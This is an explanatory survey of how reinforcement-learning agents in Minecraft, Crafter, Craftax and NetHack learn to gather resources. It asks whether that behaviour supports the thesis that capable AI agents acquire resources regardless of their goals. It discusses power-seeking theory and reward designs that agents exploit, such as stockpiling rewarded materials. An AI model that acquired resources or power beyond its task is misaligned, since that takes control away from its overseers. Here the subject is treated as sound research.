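# Resource Gathering in Crafting and Survival Games: What Trained Agents Learn from Minecraft, Crafter and NetHack

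## What these games are and what question they raise

Minecraft, Crafter and NetHack are computer games that researchers use to train and test artificial agents. In all three, the player starts with little or nothing and makes progress by collecting things. In Minecraft and Crafter, most useful objects are made from other objects, and the chain of ingredients usually leads back to wood. NetHack has no such chain. Good supplies help enormously, but a player can do well with quite different sets of them. An agent that trains for long enough in Minecraft or Crafter usually ends up gathering, because agents that gather nothing earn little reward. It is much less clear what such an agent has learned. It may have picked up a general tendency to gather resources whatever its goal, or only a few habits that earn reward in one game. The difference matters to researchers who worry about advanced AI,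 because a well-known argument in their field holds that capable agents will tend to acquire resources almost regardless of their goals.

### How the agents learn

Most of the agents in these games learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve behaviour through trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a picture of its surroundings, and picks an action, such as moving north or hitting a tree. The game then returns a new observation and a number called the reward, which is usually zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. An episode is one play of the game, from the start until the agent dies or reaches a time limit.

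An agent that cared only about the next reward would never walk to a distant forest. Training therefore aims at the return, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of the rewards still to come, with each one shrunk according to how long it takes to arrive:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, usually a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and one that arrives after 17 steps counts for 0.84, so the agent gains slightly by reaching the reward sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy also interprets γ as a guess about how long play will last. A γ of 0.99 corresponds to roughly a hundred more steps, far fewer than the 10,000 that a Crafter episode can last.

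Many agents also learn a value estimate, a prediction of the discounted reward still to come from a given state. For example, a player standing next to a crafting table with wood in hand receives no reward at that moment, but the state should have a high estimate if a pickaxe is one action away and making it is rewarded. Late rewards usually influence early actions through these estimates.

An ordinary agent has one fixed reward, while a goal-conditioned agent's policy takes a stated goal as a second input. In the simplest version, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches that goal and 0 otherwise. Such agents are useful for this question because an experimenter can change the goal without changing the rest of the agent.

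### The three games

In Minecraft, a player explores a three-dimensional world of blocks and can break nearly any of them and place them elsewhere. Players usually start by hitting a tree for wood, which they turn into planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe lets them mine stone, a stone pickaxe lets them mine iron, and an iron pickaxe lets them mine diamonds. They also have to eat, and monsters appear in the dark. The game sets no compulsory goal, and many people just build. Programs can play it through research interfaces such as Malmo and MineRL, but Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, criticized it for running slowly and lacking a settled way to score agents.

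Hafner built Crafter, a two-dimensional and much simpler relative of Minecraft. Each episode takes place in a new random world of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees only the nine-by-seven patch of cells around it and a picture of what it carries. It has 17 actions. It loses health if its food, water or rest runs out, or if a zombie or skeleton hits it. It can collect wood, stone, coal, iron and diamonds, and craft tools. The game records 22 achievements, including collecting wood, drinking, placing a table and making an iron pickaxe. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode, and its reward falls or rises by 0.1 for each point of health it loses or regains. The episode ends when health reaches zero or after 10,000 steps.

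Crafter's slow speed also limited its use. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced Craftax-Classic, a rewrite of Crafter that runs up to 250 times faster. An agent using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, played a billion steps of it in under an hour on a single graphics processor and reached about 90 per cent of the maximum reward. The full Craftax is harder, with nine floors, 65 achievements, and NetHack-style potions, spells and armour.

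NetHack dates from 1987. The hero descends through more than fifty dungeon levels, which differ each game, to fetch the Amulet of Yendor, then must escape and offer it to a god. Death is permanent. *BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, describes a player who kills monsters, solves puzzles and gathers better equipment along the way. Which equipment is useful depends on the dangers ahead. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, give the example of Medusa's island, which is surrounded by water. A can of grease keeps armour from rusting and prevents a kraken from gripping the hero, while magic that freezes the water removes the need to swim. The hero can counter Medusa's gaze by using a towel as a blindfold or turning a mirror on her. A player who carries more of these items has more ways to get past such obstacles, but no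 recipe requires any particular one. The game's score also counts gold, so an agent trained on the score has a direct reason to pick gold up, apart from anything it could buy.

### Useful things and learned tendencies

The argument that capable agents will seek resources goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and that one of these was to acquire resources. His favourite example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that even this robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it would come to seek both.

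The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps to reach something else. Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that reaching them would raise an agent's chances of success for many final goals and in many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds that agents without easy ways to acquire resources, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that gathering more is not worthwhile.

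Wood in Crafter fits the definition on a small scale. It helps a player make the table, pickaxes and swords, and get everything that depends on them. We can learn this from the rules alone, but not whether a network trained on the game will come to pursue wood, or how. Bostrom's inference assumes an agent that recognises what would help and acts on it. A trained network might do that, or its policy might produce the right actions without representing what they are for.

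The best-known mathematical result in this area also concerns optimal policies. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments where the agent can be destroyed have those symmetries. But an optimal policy is the best possible policy for a given reward, and training may not find it. The paper leaves the extension to learned policies for future work.

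Some philosophers doubt even the claim about usefulness. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reviews recent criticism by Gallow and Thorstad and attempts a more general formal treatment. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal. He also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals, which limits what we can predict from the thesis. The problem is roughly the same for a Crafter player who has time for only one trip at dusk, because wood from the forest and water from the lake make different futures possible.

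### An agent that no longer needs wood

Suppose a goal-conditioned agent trains in a world with Crafter's rules. In every episode its goal is a table, a wooden pickaxe, a stone sword or something else that requires wood. It drinks from lakes along the way to stay alive, so it already knows how to drink. Then an experimenter makes drinking from a lake the goal for the first time. The lake is thirty steps away, and there are trees to one side. Whether the agent detours to gather wood depends on what it learned in training.

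Training may have produced a task routine, in which case the agent gathers only in the situations and for the goals it met in training. If an episode starts as many others did, with grass, a tree and an empty inventory, the agent may well follow the routine and chop wood it has no use for. Another possibility is planned gathering, where the agent gathers only when its current goal requires it, and so walks to the lake. Or the agent may have acquired a gathering drive, a tendency to collect resources across goals, even where they are not needed, which leads it to the trees.

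A single trip to the lake thus leaves the task routine and the gathering drive looking alike. The experimenter has to vary the surroundings as well as the goal:

| Test | Task routine | Planned gathering | Gathering drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake goal, familiar start | Probably chops wood | Walks to the lake | Chops wood |
| Lake goal, unfamiliar terrain with trees | Little or no chopping | Walks to the lake | Chops wood |
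| New goal that needs wood, unfamiliar terrain | Often fails to chop | Chops what the goal needs | Chops, and carries on past what the goal needs |

A real agent may well fit partly in more than one column, since its network could plan for some materials and act from habit for others. If the agent never reaches the lake, the experimenter learns very little from the test, because the network may have no sensible response to a goal it hasn't seen before.

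Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He remarked that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to fill out tax returns, however many of that person's aims depend on it. A gathering drive in the games is a pattern of behaviour and involves no feeling, but it is a stronger pattern than the convergence thesis strictly requires. An agent that collects resources because they serve its goal is doing planned gathering, and so is Omohundro's chess robot when it looks for money to pay a tutor. The robot looks as though it has a drive because money and computing power help with almost any goal. Wood is useful for fewer goals, so an experimenter can tell a drive from planned gathering by choosing a goal for which wood is useless and checking whether the agent still collects it.

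A detour is stronger evidence when the agent gives up more value by taking it. Say the agent earns a reward of 1 at the lake and γ is 0.99. The direct walk of thirty steps is worth 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74. A detour that adds twenty steps reduces this to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so an agent that stops for wood loses nearly a fifth of the value for something it can't use to reach its goal. If γ is 1, there is no danger and plenty of time remains, the detour loses nothing, and a perfect planner could either take it or skip it. Bostrom makes a related point about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If acquiring extra resources had no downside, the agent could keep acquiring them indefinitely to recheck that it had made all 32.

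An agent is also prudent to bring a few spare logs to the lake if it has reason to expect another goal afterward. What it collects is surplus only if it exceeds the needs of its current goal and a sensible reserve. A gathering drive becomes the likelier explanation only when the agent collects a surplus even though doing so noticeably sets it back.

### Why a good score does not settle it

When every goal needs wood, an agent with a task routine, an agent that plans and an agent with a gathering drive all start the episode by walking to a tree and hitting it. Crafter's measure of success does not capture most of the differences that might appear later, because it records only the share of episodes in which the agent unlocked each achievement at least once. An agent that takes just enough wood for a pickaxe gets the same score as one that fills its inventory first, provided both make the pickaxe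 before they die or run out of time.

Hafner designed the random worlds so that an agent cannot get by on a memorised sequence of moves, but this rules out only the simplest routines. Because the recipes are the same in every world, a habit of chopping whenever a tree is close and wood is low works in all of them, without any understanding of what wood is for.

Collecting wood is also one of the 22 achievements, so the agent may do some early chopping for that reward rather than for a pickaxe. A high value estimate for states in which the agent holds wood is ambiguous too, because those states tend to come before reward in training, whatever the agent has learned to do about it. The Craftax-Classic agent that collects 90 per cent of the maximum reward has certainly learned to gather. Finding out which kind of gathering it learned requires testing it where wood no longer helps. The ordinary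 game can't provide that test because it rewards tables and pickaxes in every episode.

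## How recipes and tool requirements make gathering compulsory

Crafter's recipes and tool requirements form a tech tree, which sets the materials and tools a player needs before it can get others. Most of the tree depends on wood, so an agent that never collects any can do little else. Minecraft has a similar tech tree, Craftax has a looser one, and NetHack has hardly any. How much we can learn from an agent's gathering depends on these differences.

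### From a tree to a diamond

A Crafter player can collect wood from a tree with bare hands, use some of it to build a table, and make a wooden pickaxe from more wood while next to the table. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of data and trained models for Crafter research, lists what each pickaxe can break. The wooden pickaxe breaks stone and coal. Wood and stone make a stone pickaxe, which breaks iron. The player also builds a furnace from stone and, when near a table and a furnace, can combine wood, coal and iron into an iron pickaxe, the only one that breaks diamond. If the player tries any of these actions without the right materials or tool, the action has no effect and the step still passes.

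The longest path through the tree has eight achievements: wood, table, wooden pickaxe, stone, stone pickaxe, iron, iron pickaxe and diamond. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts eight levels. *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives a depth of seven, presumably because it counts the steps between achievements.

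An agent that acts at random rarely gets far along this route. In Hafner's tests, such an agent collected wood in 24.4 per cent of episodes, placed a table in 4.4 per cent and made a wooden pickaxe in 0.3 per cent. Its success rate for stone rounded to zero. Human experts with several hours of practice collected wood and made a wooden pickaxe in all 100 of their recorded games, but reached iron in only 53 and a diamond in 12.

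Apart from collecting wood itself, Crafter has 21 achievements, and 13 of them are impossible without wood:

| Relation to wood | Achievements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Wood itself | Collect wood | 1 |
| Uses wood directly | Place table; make wooden, stone and iron pickaxes; make wooden, stone and iron swords | 7 |
| Needs a pickaxe, and so wood | Collect stone, coal, iron and diamond; place stone; place furnace | 6 |
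| Possible without wood | Collect drink; collect sapling; place plant; eat plant; eat cow; wake up; defeat zombie; defeat skeleton | 8 |

The other materials are needed for fewer achievements. Stone is a prerequisite for eight other achievements, and coal and iron for three each. Diamond is a prerequisite for none, because no Crafter recipe uses it. An agent would therefore have less reason to hoard diamonds than wood.

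The achievements in the last row can be hard. The human experts ate a plant in only 8 of their 100 games, fewer than they found a diamond in, and a sapling takes hundreds of steps to ripen. But these achievements unlock very few others. A sapling leads only to a plant and then a meal. Qi and colleagues note that waking up and placing a plant don't help with later exploration.

### Minecraft's longer route and Craftax's looser one

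Minecraft adds crafting steps before the first pickaxe. According to a beginners' guide on the official Minecraft site, one piece of wood makes four planks, and four planks make a crafting table. The player then needs sticks, also made from planks, to make a pickaxe. *BAR* (2025) describes a Minecraft agent that reasons backwards from its goal. In one example, the agent cuts two logs and makes its sticks and table, but is then one plank short of a pickaxe and has to go back to the trees.

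From there the order is much the same as in Crafter, except that the player smelts iron ore into ingots. *CrafterDojo* counts eleven kinds of item needed before a diamond in Minecraft and nine in Crafter. The time required differs far more, with a diamond taking a median of 23,975 steps in Minecraft and 712 in Crafter. The Crafter figure comes from a highly trained agent.

Players can skip part of Minecraft's route. According to the gaming site Sportskeeda, a bonus chest at the start of the game may hold a stone pickaxe, and a player who comes across enough ingots can go directly to an iron one. Unless they find a ready-made iron pickaxe, players still need wood, because an iron pickaxe has a wooden handle and has to be made at a crafting table.

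The full Craftax keeps Crafter's chain on its top floor and adds more uses for wood. Players combine it with stone to make arrows, with coal to make torches, and with diamonds to make the best pickaxe and sword. There are eight more floors below. According to *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026), the ladder down on each of the seven floors between the top and the bottom stays locked until the player has killed eight hostile creatures.

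The chests make this looser than Crafter, although it looks stricter. The ladder from the top floor has no kill requirement, so a player that can walk to it can enter the Dungeon, the first floor down, empty-handed. Each ordinary chest has a one-in-five chance of holding a pickaxe or a sword, of any grade up to diamond. Opening five chests gives a player about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. With a good enough pickaxe, it could go back up and mine stone, coal and iron without having gathered any wood.

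In practice, a player needs more than bare fists to survive long enough to do this, though the rules don't strictly forbid fighting with them. An orc soldier in the Dungeon has seven points of health, and a punch removes one. A wooden sword kills it in four hits and an iron sword in two. Further down, a Fire Elemental has 14 points of health and blocks 90 per cent of physical damage, so a player that had not raised its own strength would need 140 punches to kill it. Matthews and colleagues say that beating one takes either a suitably enchanted sword or magic.

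Torches are a similar case. In one set of Craftax tests in *CODE-SHARP* (2026), the agent has to craft a wooden pickaxe, a stone pickaxe and torches on the top floor before it looks for the ladder. Torches light up the dark floors, and their materials are easiest to find at the top. Crafting them first is good preparation, but the game doesn't require it, since 60 per cent of ordinary chests also contain torches. *CODE-SHARP* also reports that, to its authors' knowledge, no algorithm trained on Craftax had got beyond the first four levels.

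### Supplies without recipes

A NetHack hero starts with equipment that depends on the chosen role. A samurai, for instance, has swords, a bow and armour from the first turn, so the hero doesn't have to begin by collecting wood empty-handed, as players do in Minecraft and Crafter. Much of what the hero picks up afterward helps with almost any plan. Food prevents starvation, armour makes monsters miss more often, and a scroll of teleportation can get the hero out of a losing fight.

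Most of these supplies have substitutes. A hungry hero can eat a ration, eat a monster it has just killed, or pray, which usually cures severe hunger if the hero is on good terms with its god and hasn't prayed recently. Expert players have even won without eating, and others without wearing armour, though these restrictions made the game much harder. In Crafter, however, even an expert can't make a stone pickaxe without wood.

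NetHack has a few strict requirements. The hero must collect a particular bell, candelabrum and book and use them together to open the way to the Amulet. These requirements come near the end of a very long game, and until then the hero can choose among many sets of equipment. Hafner attributes much of the game's difficulty to how much a player has to know about its many items and their effects. An agent learning NetHack therefore has to work out which supplies are worth having, whereas an agent learning Crafter mostly has to discover what order to get them in.

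### Required and widely useful resources

We can state the difference exactly. Let P(g | R) be the probability that the best possible player reaches goal g when resource R is available, and let P(g | no R) be the same probability when the world contains none of it. Then, for a goal that the player can reach at all:

- R is useful for g if P(g | R) > P(g | no R).
- R is required for g if P(g | no R) = 0.

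A resource is widely useful if it meets the first condition for many goals. The comparison in that condition already accounts for the effort of gathering R, because the best player collects R only when the trip is worthwhile. Bostrom's definition of a convergent goal requires only the first condition, across many goals and situations. The second condition is a much stronger kind of dependence, and wood in Crafter meets it for 13 achievements. Armour in NetHack meets the first condition for a great many plans but the second for almost none.

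Wood can also help with the eight achievements that don't require it. A sword shortens fights with zombies and skeletons, and a wooden pickaxe lets the player mine stone, which is useful for shelter. Trained agents in *CrafterDojo* built stone shelters on water to sleep out of reach of monsters, and they placed stones to block skeletons' arrows. Waking up and defeating a zombie are therefore poor goals for an experiment that needs wood to be useless, as in the test with the lake. Taking a short, safe walk to water or collecting a sapling from the grass is a better goal.

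The two kinds of resource also give an agent different experience to learn from. In Crafter, the agent chops wood in every episode in which it makes a stone pickaxe, so training gives it no reason to separate the two. A NetHack agent may do well in some games with good armour and in others without it, and the comparison could teach it when armour is worth a detour, though whether it learns this depends on the agent.

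### What the designers chose

Hafner gave Crafter a tech tree to test how agents explore. Achievements that depend on one another test whether an agent can explore deeply, and independent ones test whether it explores widely. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds a different tree by keeping Crafter's 22 achievements and changing the rules behind them. In one example, mining stone yields diamonds and a table requires two diamonds. The player still needs a table to make any of the six tools, so diamonds, which no other achievement needs in ordinary Crafter, become a prerequisite for at least seven achievements.

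Some rewrites of the tech tree would make the game unplayable. If a player needed a wooden pickaxe to cut wood and wood to make the pickaxe, they could never get either. Tang and colleagues search each new tech tree to rule out such loops, and they simulate unlocking every achievement to check that the world contains enough material. Ordinary Crafter has no such loop because its designer let players cut wood by hand.

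Designers also decide how scarce each resource is. Diamonds are very rare on Craftax's top floor and plentiful in the Troll Mines, five floors down, which gives a player who wants them a reason to descend. Crafter lets a player carry nine of each item, while Craftax allows 99. An agent that collected as many logs as it could carry would therefore stop at nine in Crafter and 99 in Craftax, although its underlying tendency might be the same.

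How often an agent needs more wood depends partly on whether it can move its crafting table. A Minecraft player can pick up the table and carry it. In Crafter the table stays where the player put it, and in Craftax the player can remove it but doesn't get the wood back. An agent that finds iron far from its first table may therefore need wood for a second one, so in Crafter it often makes sense to carry a few spare logs into the mountains.

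By design, Crafter and Craftax change the map between episodes but not the recipes. Craftax also shuffles the effects of its potions, so a red potion may heal in one episode and harm in the next. In both games, an agent has to search for trees in every episode, but it never has to relearn whether it needs them.

### What a built-in need can and cannot show

The figure of 13 out of 21 depends on which achievements Hafner chose to list, so it does not measure instrumental convergence. Without the six achievements for making tools, the share would have been 7 out of 15, even with every recipe unchanged. More achievements for eating and drinking would have lowered it further. Bostrom's thesis concerns a wide range of possible goals and situations, and Crafter's achievements are not a random sample from that range.

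Researchers like games with tech trees because long chains of prerequisites make hard tests, so a survey of popular test games would find shared resources more often than a survey of all possible worlds. The altered worlds of *Mars* vary widely in their rules but have the same bias, because Tang and colleagues guarantee that every tool has a practical use so that agents have a reason to craft.

The games' tech tree resembles real life, where people need materials to make tools and used stone before iron. But we knew this before anyone built Crafter, and an agent that learns to chop virtual trees adds no evidence for it. Real economies also offer more substitutes. Someone who wants a pickaxe can buy one, borrow one or pay somebody else to dig. The money and computing power in Omohundro's examples are more like NetHack's armour than Crafter's wood, because they help with many plans but few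 of those plans depend on one particular source of them.

Turner and colleagues avoid relying on a hand-picked list because their theorems cover most reward functions. They still assume that the environment has certain symmetries, and an agent's success in Crafter can't show how many other environments have them.

The games are better suited to studying what an agent learns when many of its goals depend on the same means. It helps that the designers wrote the need for wood into the rules, because an experimenter can look up which goals require it.

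## How reward for later goals comes to reinforce gathering

An agent that starts with a random policy doesn't know which materials the recipes require. It has to learn from reward that chopping trees is worth the time, but much of the reward that depends on wood comes long after the chopping. Reinforcement learning can pass credit back from a late reward to an early action, but the credit shrinks as the delay grows. Designers therefore usually add rewards along the way, often for collecting materials, which makes it harder to tell why a trained agent gathers.

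### From the pickaxe back to the tree

Suppose a Crafter agent's only reward is 1 for making a wooden pickaxe. At first, its actions are close to random and its value estimates are close to zero. In one episode, by chance, it chops enough wood, places a table and tries the pickaxe action while standing next to it. Training on the resulting reward raises the value estimate for the state just before, in which the agent had wood and a table nearby. It also makes the pickaxe action more likely in that state.

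The higher estimate now does some of the work of a reward. The next time the agent places a table, it moves from a state with a low estimate to one with a high estimate. The algorithm measures this gain as the advantage, which in its simplest form is

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s) is the estimate for the state the agent left, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it reached. Suppose placing a table earns no reward but raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.9. If γ is 0.99, the advantage is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.2, or about 0.69. PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely (Cornelisse, 2026, *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*), so the agent places tables more often. This raises the estimate for holding wood without a table, and eventually chopping has a positive advantage too.

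Most algorithms look further than one step ahead. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains its policy on 16-step sequences that the model generates. A value estimate at the end of each sequence stands in for all later reward. Credit for a reward 600 steps away has to pass through nearly forty such stretches, and a bad estimate at any point can distort it.

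Once the agent chops reliably, its estimate of future reward before chopping already includes the expected pickaxe, so the advantage of chopping shrinks toward zero. Training has produced a policy that chops in states of that kind, but it hasn't necessarily stored any connection between chopping and the pickaxe. DreamerV3's model of the game may contain such a connection, because it predicts what follows from each action. But during play, the agent samples its moves directly from the policy without planning ahead.

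### A reward 600 steps away

Games of Crafter last long enough for the discount factor γ to matter. The trained agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) had a median episode of 632 steps in Craftax-Classic. If a reward of 1 comes 600 steps after the agent collects its first log, its value at the time of collection is γ⁶⁰⁰. The table also gives the value for a delay of 24,000 steps, about as many as an experienced human needs to get a diamond in Minecraft with mouse and keyboard.

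| Discount factor | Value after 600 steps | Value after 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |
| 0.997 (DreamerV3) | 0.16 | 5 × 10⁻³² |
| 0.999 (OpenAI's VPT) | 0.55 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ |

These figures are generous because they assume that the agent will always reach the reward once it has the log, which an untrained agent almost never does. Hafner's random agent made even a wooden pickaxe in only about one in eighty of the episodes in which it collected wood. The chance of reaching a diamond is so small that most training runs would start with no successful example to learn from.

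A perfect player with no better option would still gather wood for a value of 0.002, and theorems about optimal policies, such as those of Turner and colleagues, apply however small the reward is. But a network learns from noisy samples, and in Crafter losing one health point reduces the reward by 0.1, about forty times the discounted value of the distant reward when the agent is at the log. Some algorithms amplify weak signals, but this amplifies the noise too. To avoid this, DreamerV3 scales down large returns and leaves small ones unchanged. An agent trained only on the final reward therefore barely learns to gather at a discount factor of 0.99, and in a game as long as Minecraft it learns almost nothing about gathering at any of the three discount factors.

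Intermediate rewards greatly raise the value of collecting the first log. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each of the eight achievements from wood to diamond, spaced evenly over the 600 steps. With γ at 0.99, the seven rewards after the first log have a combined discounted value of 0.73 when the agent collects that log. The table contributes 0.42 of this and the diamond only 0.002. With γ at 0.997, the seven are worth 2.84, of which the diamond contributes about 6 per cent. In a real game, the table usually comes much sooner after the first log, so its share would be larger. An agent trained this way learns to chop mainly because of the rewards for what it can make soon afterward.

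### What the designers pay for

In Crafter, an agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it collects wood in an episode and nothing for collecting more. Hafner points out that players have to repeat several early tasks, such as collecting resources, to progress. The agent therefore needs a second log but gets no direct reward for it. Craftax also rewards each achievement only once, but gives larger rewards for harder ones. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) reports a maximum reward of 226, an average of more than three points for each of the 67 achievements Cornelisse counts.

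DreamerV3's Minecraft task works much like Crafter. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024), which copies the set-up, lists twelve milestones, each giving a reward of 1 at most once per episode. Five are wooden items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. Three are stone items (cobblestone, a furnace and a stone pickaxe), and three are iron (the ore, an ingot and an iron pickaxe). The last is a diamond.

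DreamerV3's twelve items come from MineRL, the Minecraft research interface, whose diamond task has two versions. Like DreamerV3, the standard version rewards only the first of each item, but the rewards rise from 1 for a log to 1,024 for a diamond. The dense version gives a reward every time the agent obtains one of the items, so a second log is rewarded as much as the first. MineRL also has a tree-chopping task in which wood itself is the goal, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every log until it has 64.

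In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play Minecraft, largely from videos, and capped how many of most items could earn reward. They set the caps by working backwards from a diamond pickaxe to estimate how much of each item a human player might gather. The agent earns an eighth of a point for each log up to eight, a twentieth for each plank up to twenty, and a full point for one crafting table. Later items earn more, with 4 points for an iron pickaxe and 8 for a diamond pickaxe. Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no cap because they wanted the agent to keep producing them.

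Unlike all of these, the usual NetHack task gives a reward at each step equal to the increase in the game's score, which counts gold, experience and how deep the hero has gone. A second gold piece therefore earns as much reward as the first, while food and armour earn none when the hero picks them up.

| Rule | What earns reward | Does a second unit earn anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter and Craftax | First unlock of each achievement | No |
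| DreamerV3 in Minecraft | First of each of twelve items | No |
| MineRL diamond task, standard | First of each item | No |
| MineRL diamond task, dense | Every listed item | Yes |
| MineRL tree-chopping | Every log, up to 64 | Yes |
| VPT | Items up to a cap, with no cap on diamonds or diamond pickaxes | Yes for logs, planks and other bulk items, up to the cap |
| NetHack score | Gold, experience and depth | Yes for gold, no for food or armour |

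### When collecting is itself a goal

All of these rules for Crafter and Minecraft reward collecting wood directly. An agent trained under them would learn to chop even if wood had no use, so its chopping doesn't show that it discovered a means to something else. In the evenly spaced example, the direct reward of 1 for the first log makes up 58 per cent of the value of chopping it when γ is 0.99, and 26 per cent when γ is 0.997. The agent learned to gather partly as an end and partly as a means, in proportions that depend on the designers' choice of γ.

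When a game rewards only the first log, collecting later logs is better evidence that reward for later goals reinforces gathering. A Crafter agent earns nothing for extra wood until it makes something, so the reward for tables and tools could explain why it goes back for more. A simpler explanation is that the agent has learned to chop whenever it faces a tree and collects a second log by habit. Because the agent can see its inventory, an experimenter could test this by checking whether it chops less when it already has enough wood for the next tool.

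Food and armour in NetHack are the table's clearest examples of items that bring no reward themselves but help the agent get reward later. For an agent trained on the score, the only reason to pick up a ration is that a hero who stays alive can score more points. So if the agent learns to carry food, it has learned something about what food leads to.

Rewarding an agent for gathering materials can also discourage it from using them. Baker and colleagues made the reward per plank small because they expected that a larger one might lead the agent to stockpile planks instead of making a crafting table. They describe a similar problem that remained with cobblestone. The agent earns that reward fastest by digging straight down as soon as it has a wooden pickaxe, leaving the crafting table on the surface. But it needs a table again to make a stone pickaxe, so it would do better to take a few seconds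 to pick up the table first.

The VPT agent did not hoard wood, however. It needed only five logs to obtain everything on its reward list, and Baker and colleagues rewarded it for three more because spare wood makes useful fuel and sticks. The agent rarely collected them. Skipping them could have been sensible, because chopping delays later rewards. Even when the agent is already facing a tree, a log takes 60 steps to chop, and with γ at 0.999 that delay reduces the value of all later reward by about 6 per cent. Stopping for a log worth an eighth of a point therefore loses value if the agent can expect more than about 2.1 points of discounted reward from carrying on. The rewards on the list before the first diamond add up to 24 points, so it could often expect that much.

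### Taking the rewards away

None of the papers that introduced Crafter, VPT and DreamerV3 reports the obvious test, which is to train the same agent with and without the intermediate rewards. The nearest results come from Hafner, who trained two Crafter agents without any of the game's reward, using only exploration bonuses for reaching unfamiliar or poorly predicted states. They reached 2.1 and 2.0 per cent on Crafter's score, an average of success rates that gives extra weight to rare achievements. Random play reached 1.6 per cent, and the best agent trained with the game's reward reached 10 per cent.

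*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes C-TeC, an exploration method that trains an agent in Craftax-Classic without any task reward. The agent unlocked more achievements than agents using three older exploration bonuses. It received no reward specifically for wood, so it seems more likely to have learned gathering as a means to make tools, which open up new places to explore. But collecting a first log also puts the agent in a new state, so an exploration bonus may well reward the log directly.

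In one VPT experiment, Baker and colleagues trained an agent from a random start, without any videos, and it never learned to collect logs reliably. This isn't the missing test, because the agent could still earn every item reward on the list. It almost never earned the early ones, and an agent can't learn from an intermediate reward until it stumbles on it. A log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and if each action has an even chance of being an attack, the chance of that is one in 2⁶⁰. The agent did sometimes find sticks by breaking leaves.

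Training an agent on the diamond alone would probably fail for the same reason, and we would learn little from that failure about whether agents can discover the means to a goal. It would be more useful to remove only the reward for wood and keep those for tables and tools. With γ at 0.99, the reward for a table placed 20 steps after the first log retains 82% of its value at that log. Even Hafner's random agent sometimes placed a table, so a learning agent would come across that reward fairly often. It would very likely still learn to chop wood, and it could only have done so because of what wood makes possible.

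### Agents that start from recorded play

Baker and colleagues got around the problem of the first log by having the agent copy people. They recorded the key presses and mouse movements of paid players for about 2,000 hours and trained a network to infer these actions from video. They used that network to label 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, then trained a second network to imitate the players. Without any reward, the second network chopped trees and made planks. It sometimes made crafting tables too, but only 0.19 per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It gathered wood because it imitated people, who presumably gathered it to make things.

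Reinforcement learning came last, after the agent had trained further by imitating videos about the early game. Over about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes with the capped rewards, the agent learned to make an iron pickaxe in more than 80 per cent of episodes, find diamonds in almost 20 per cent and make a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. People given the same goal managed 57, 15 and 12 per cent respectively.

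To get that far, Baker and colleagues had to add a penalty for drifting away from the imitating network. Without it, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think it forgot how to make a pickaxe while it was still learning to earn the early rewards. If so, the reward for gathering helped erase the skills that use the gathered materials, before the agent had earned any reward for those skills.

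Dreamer 4 relies even more on recordings. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of the paid players' games and never let it practise in Minecraft itself. It first learned to predict how the game responds to actions. Then it learned to imitate players and predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improved its policy by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation. In September 2025 it became the first agent to get diamonds from recorded play alone. Across 1,000 hour-long games, it made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent, made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

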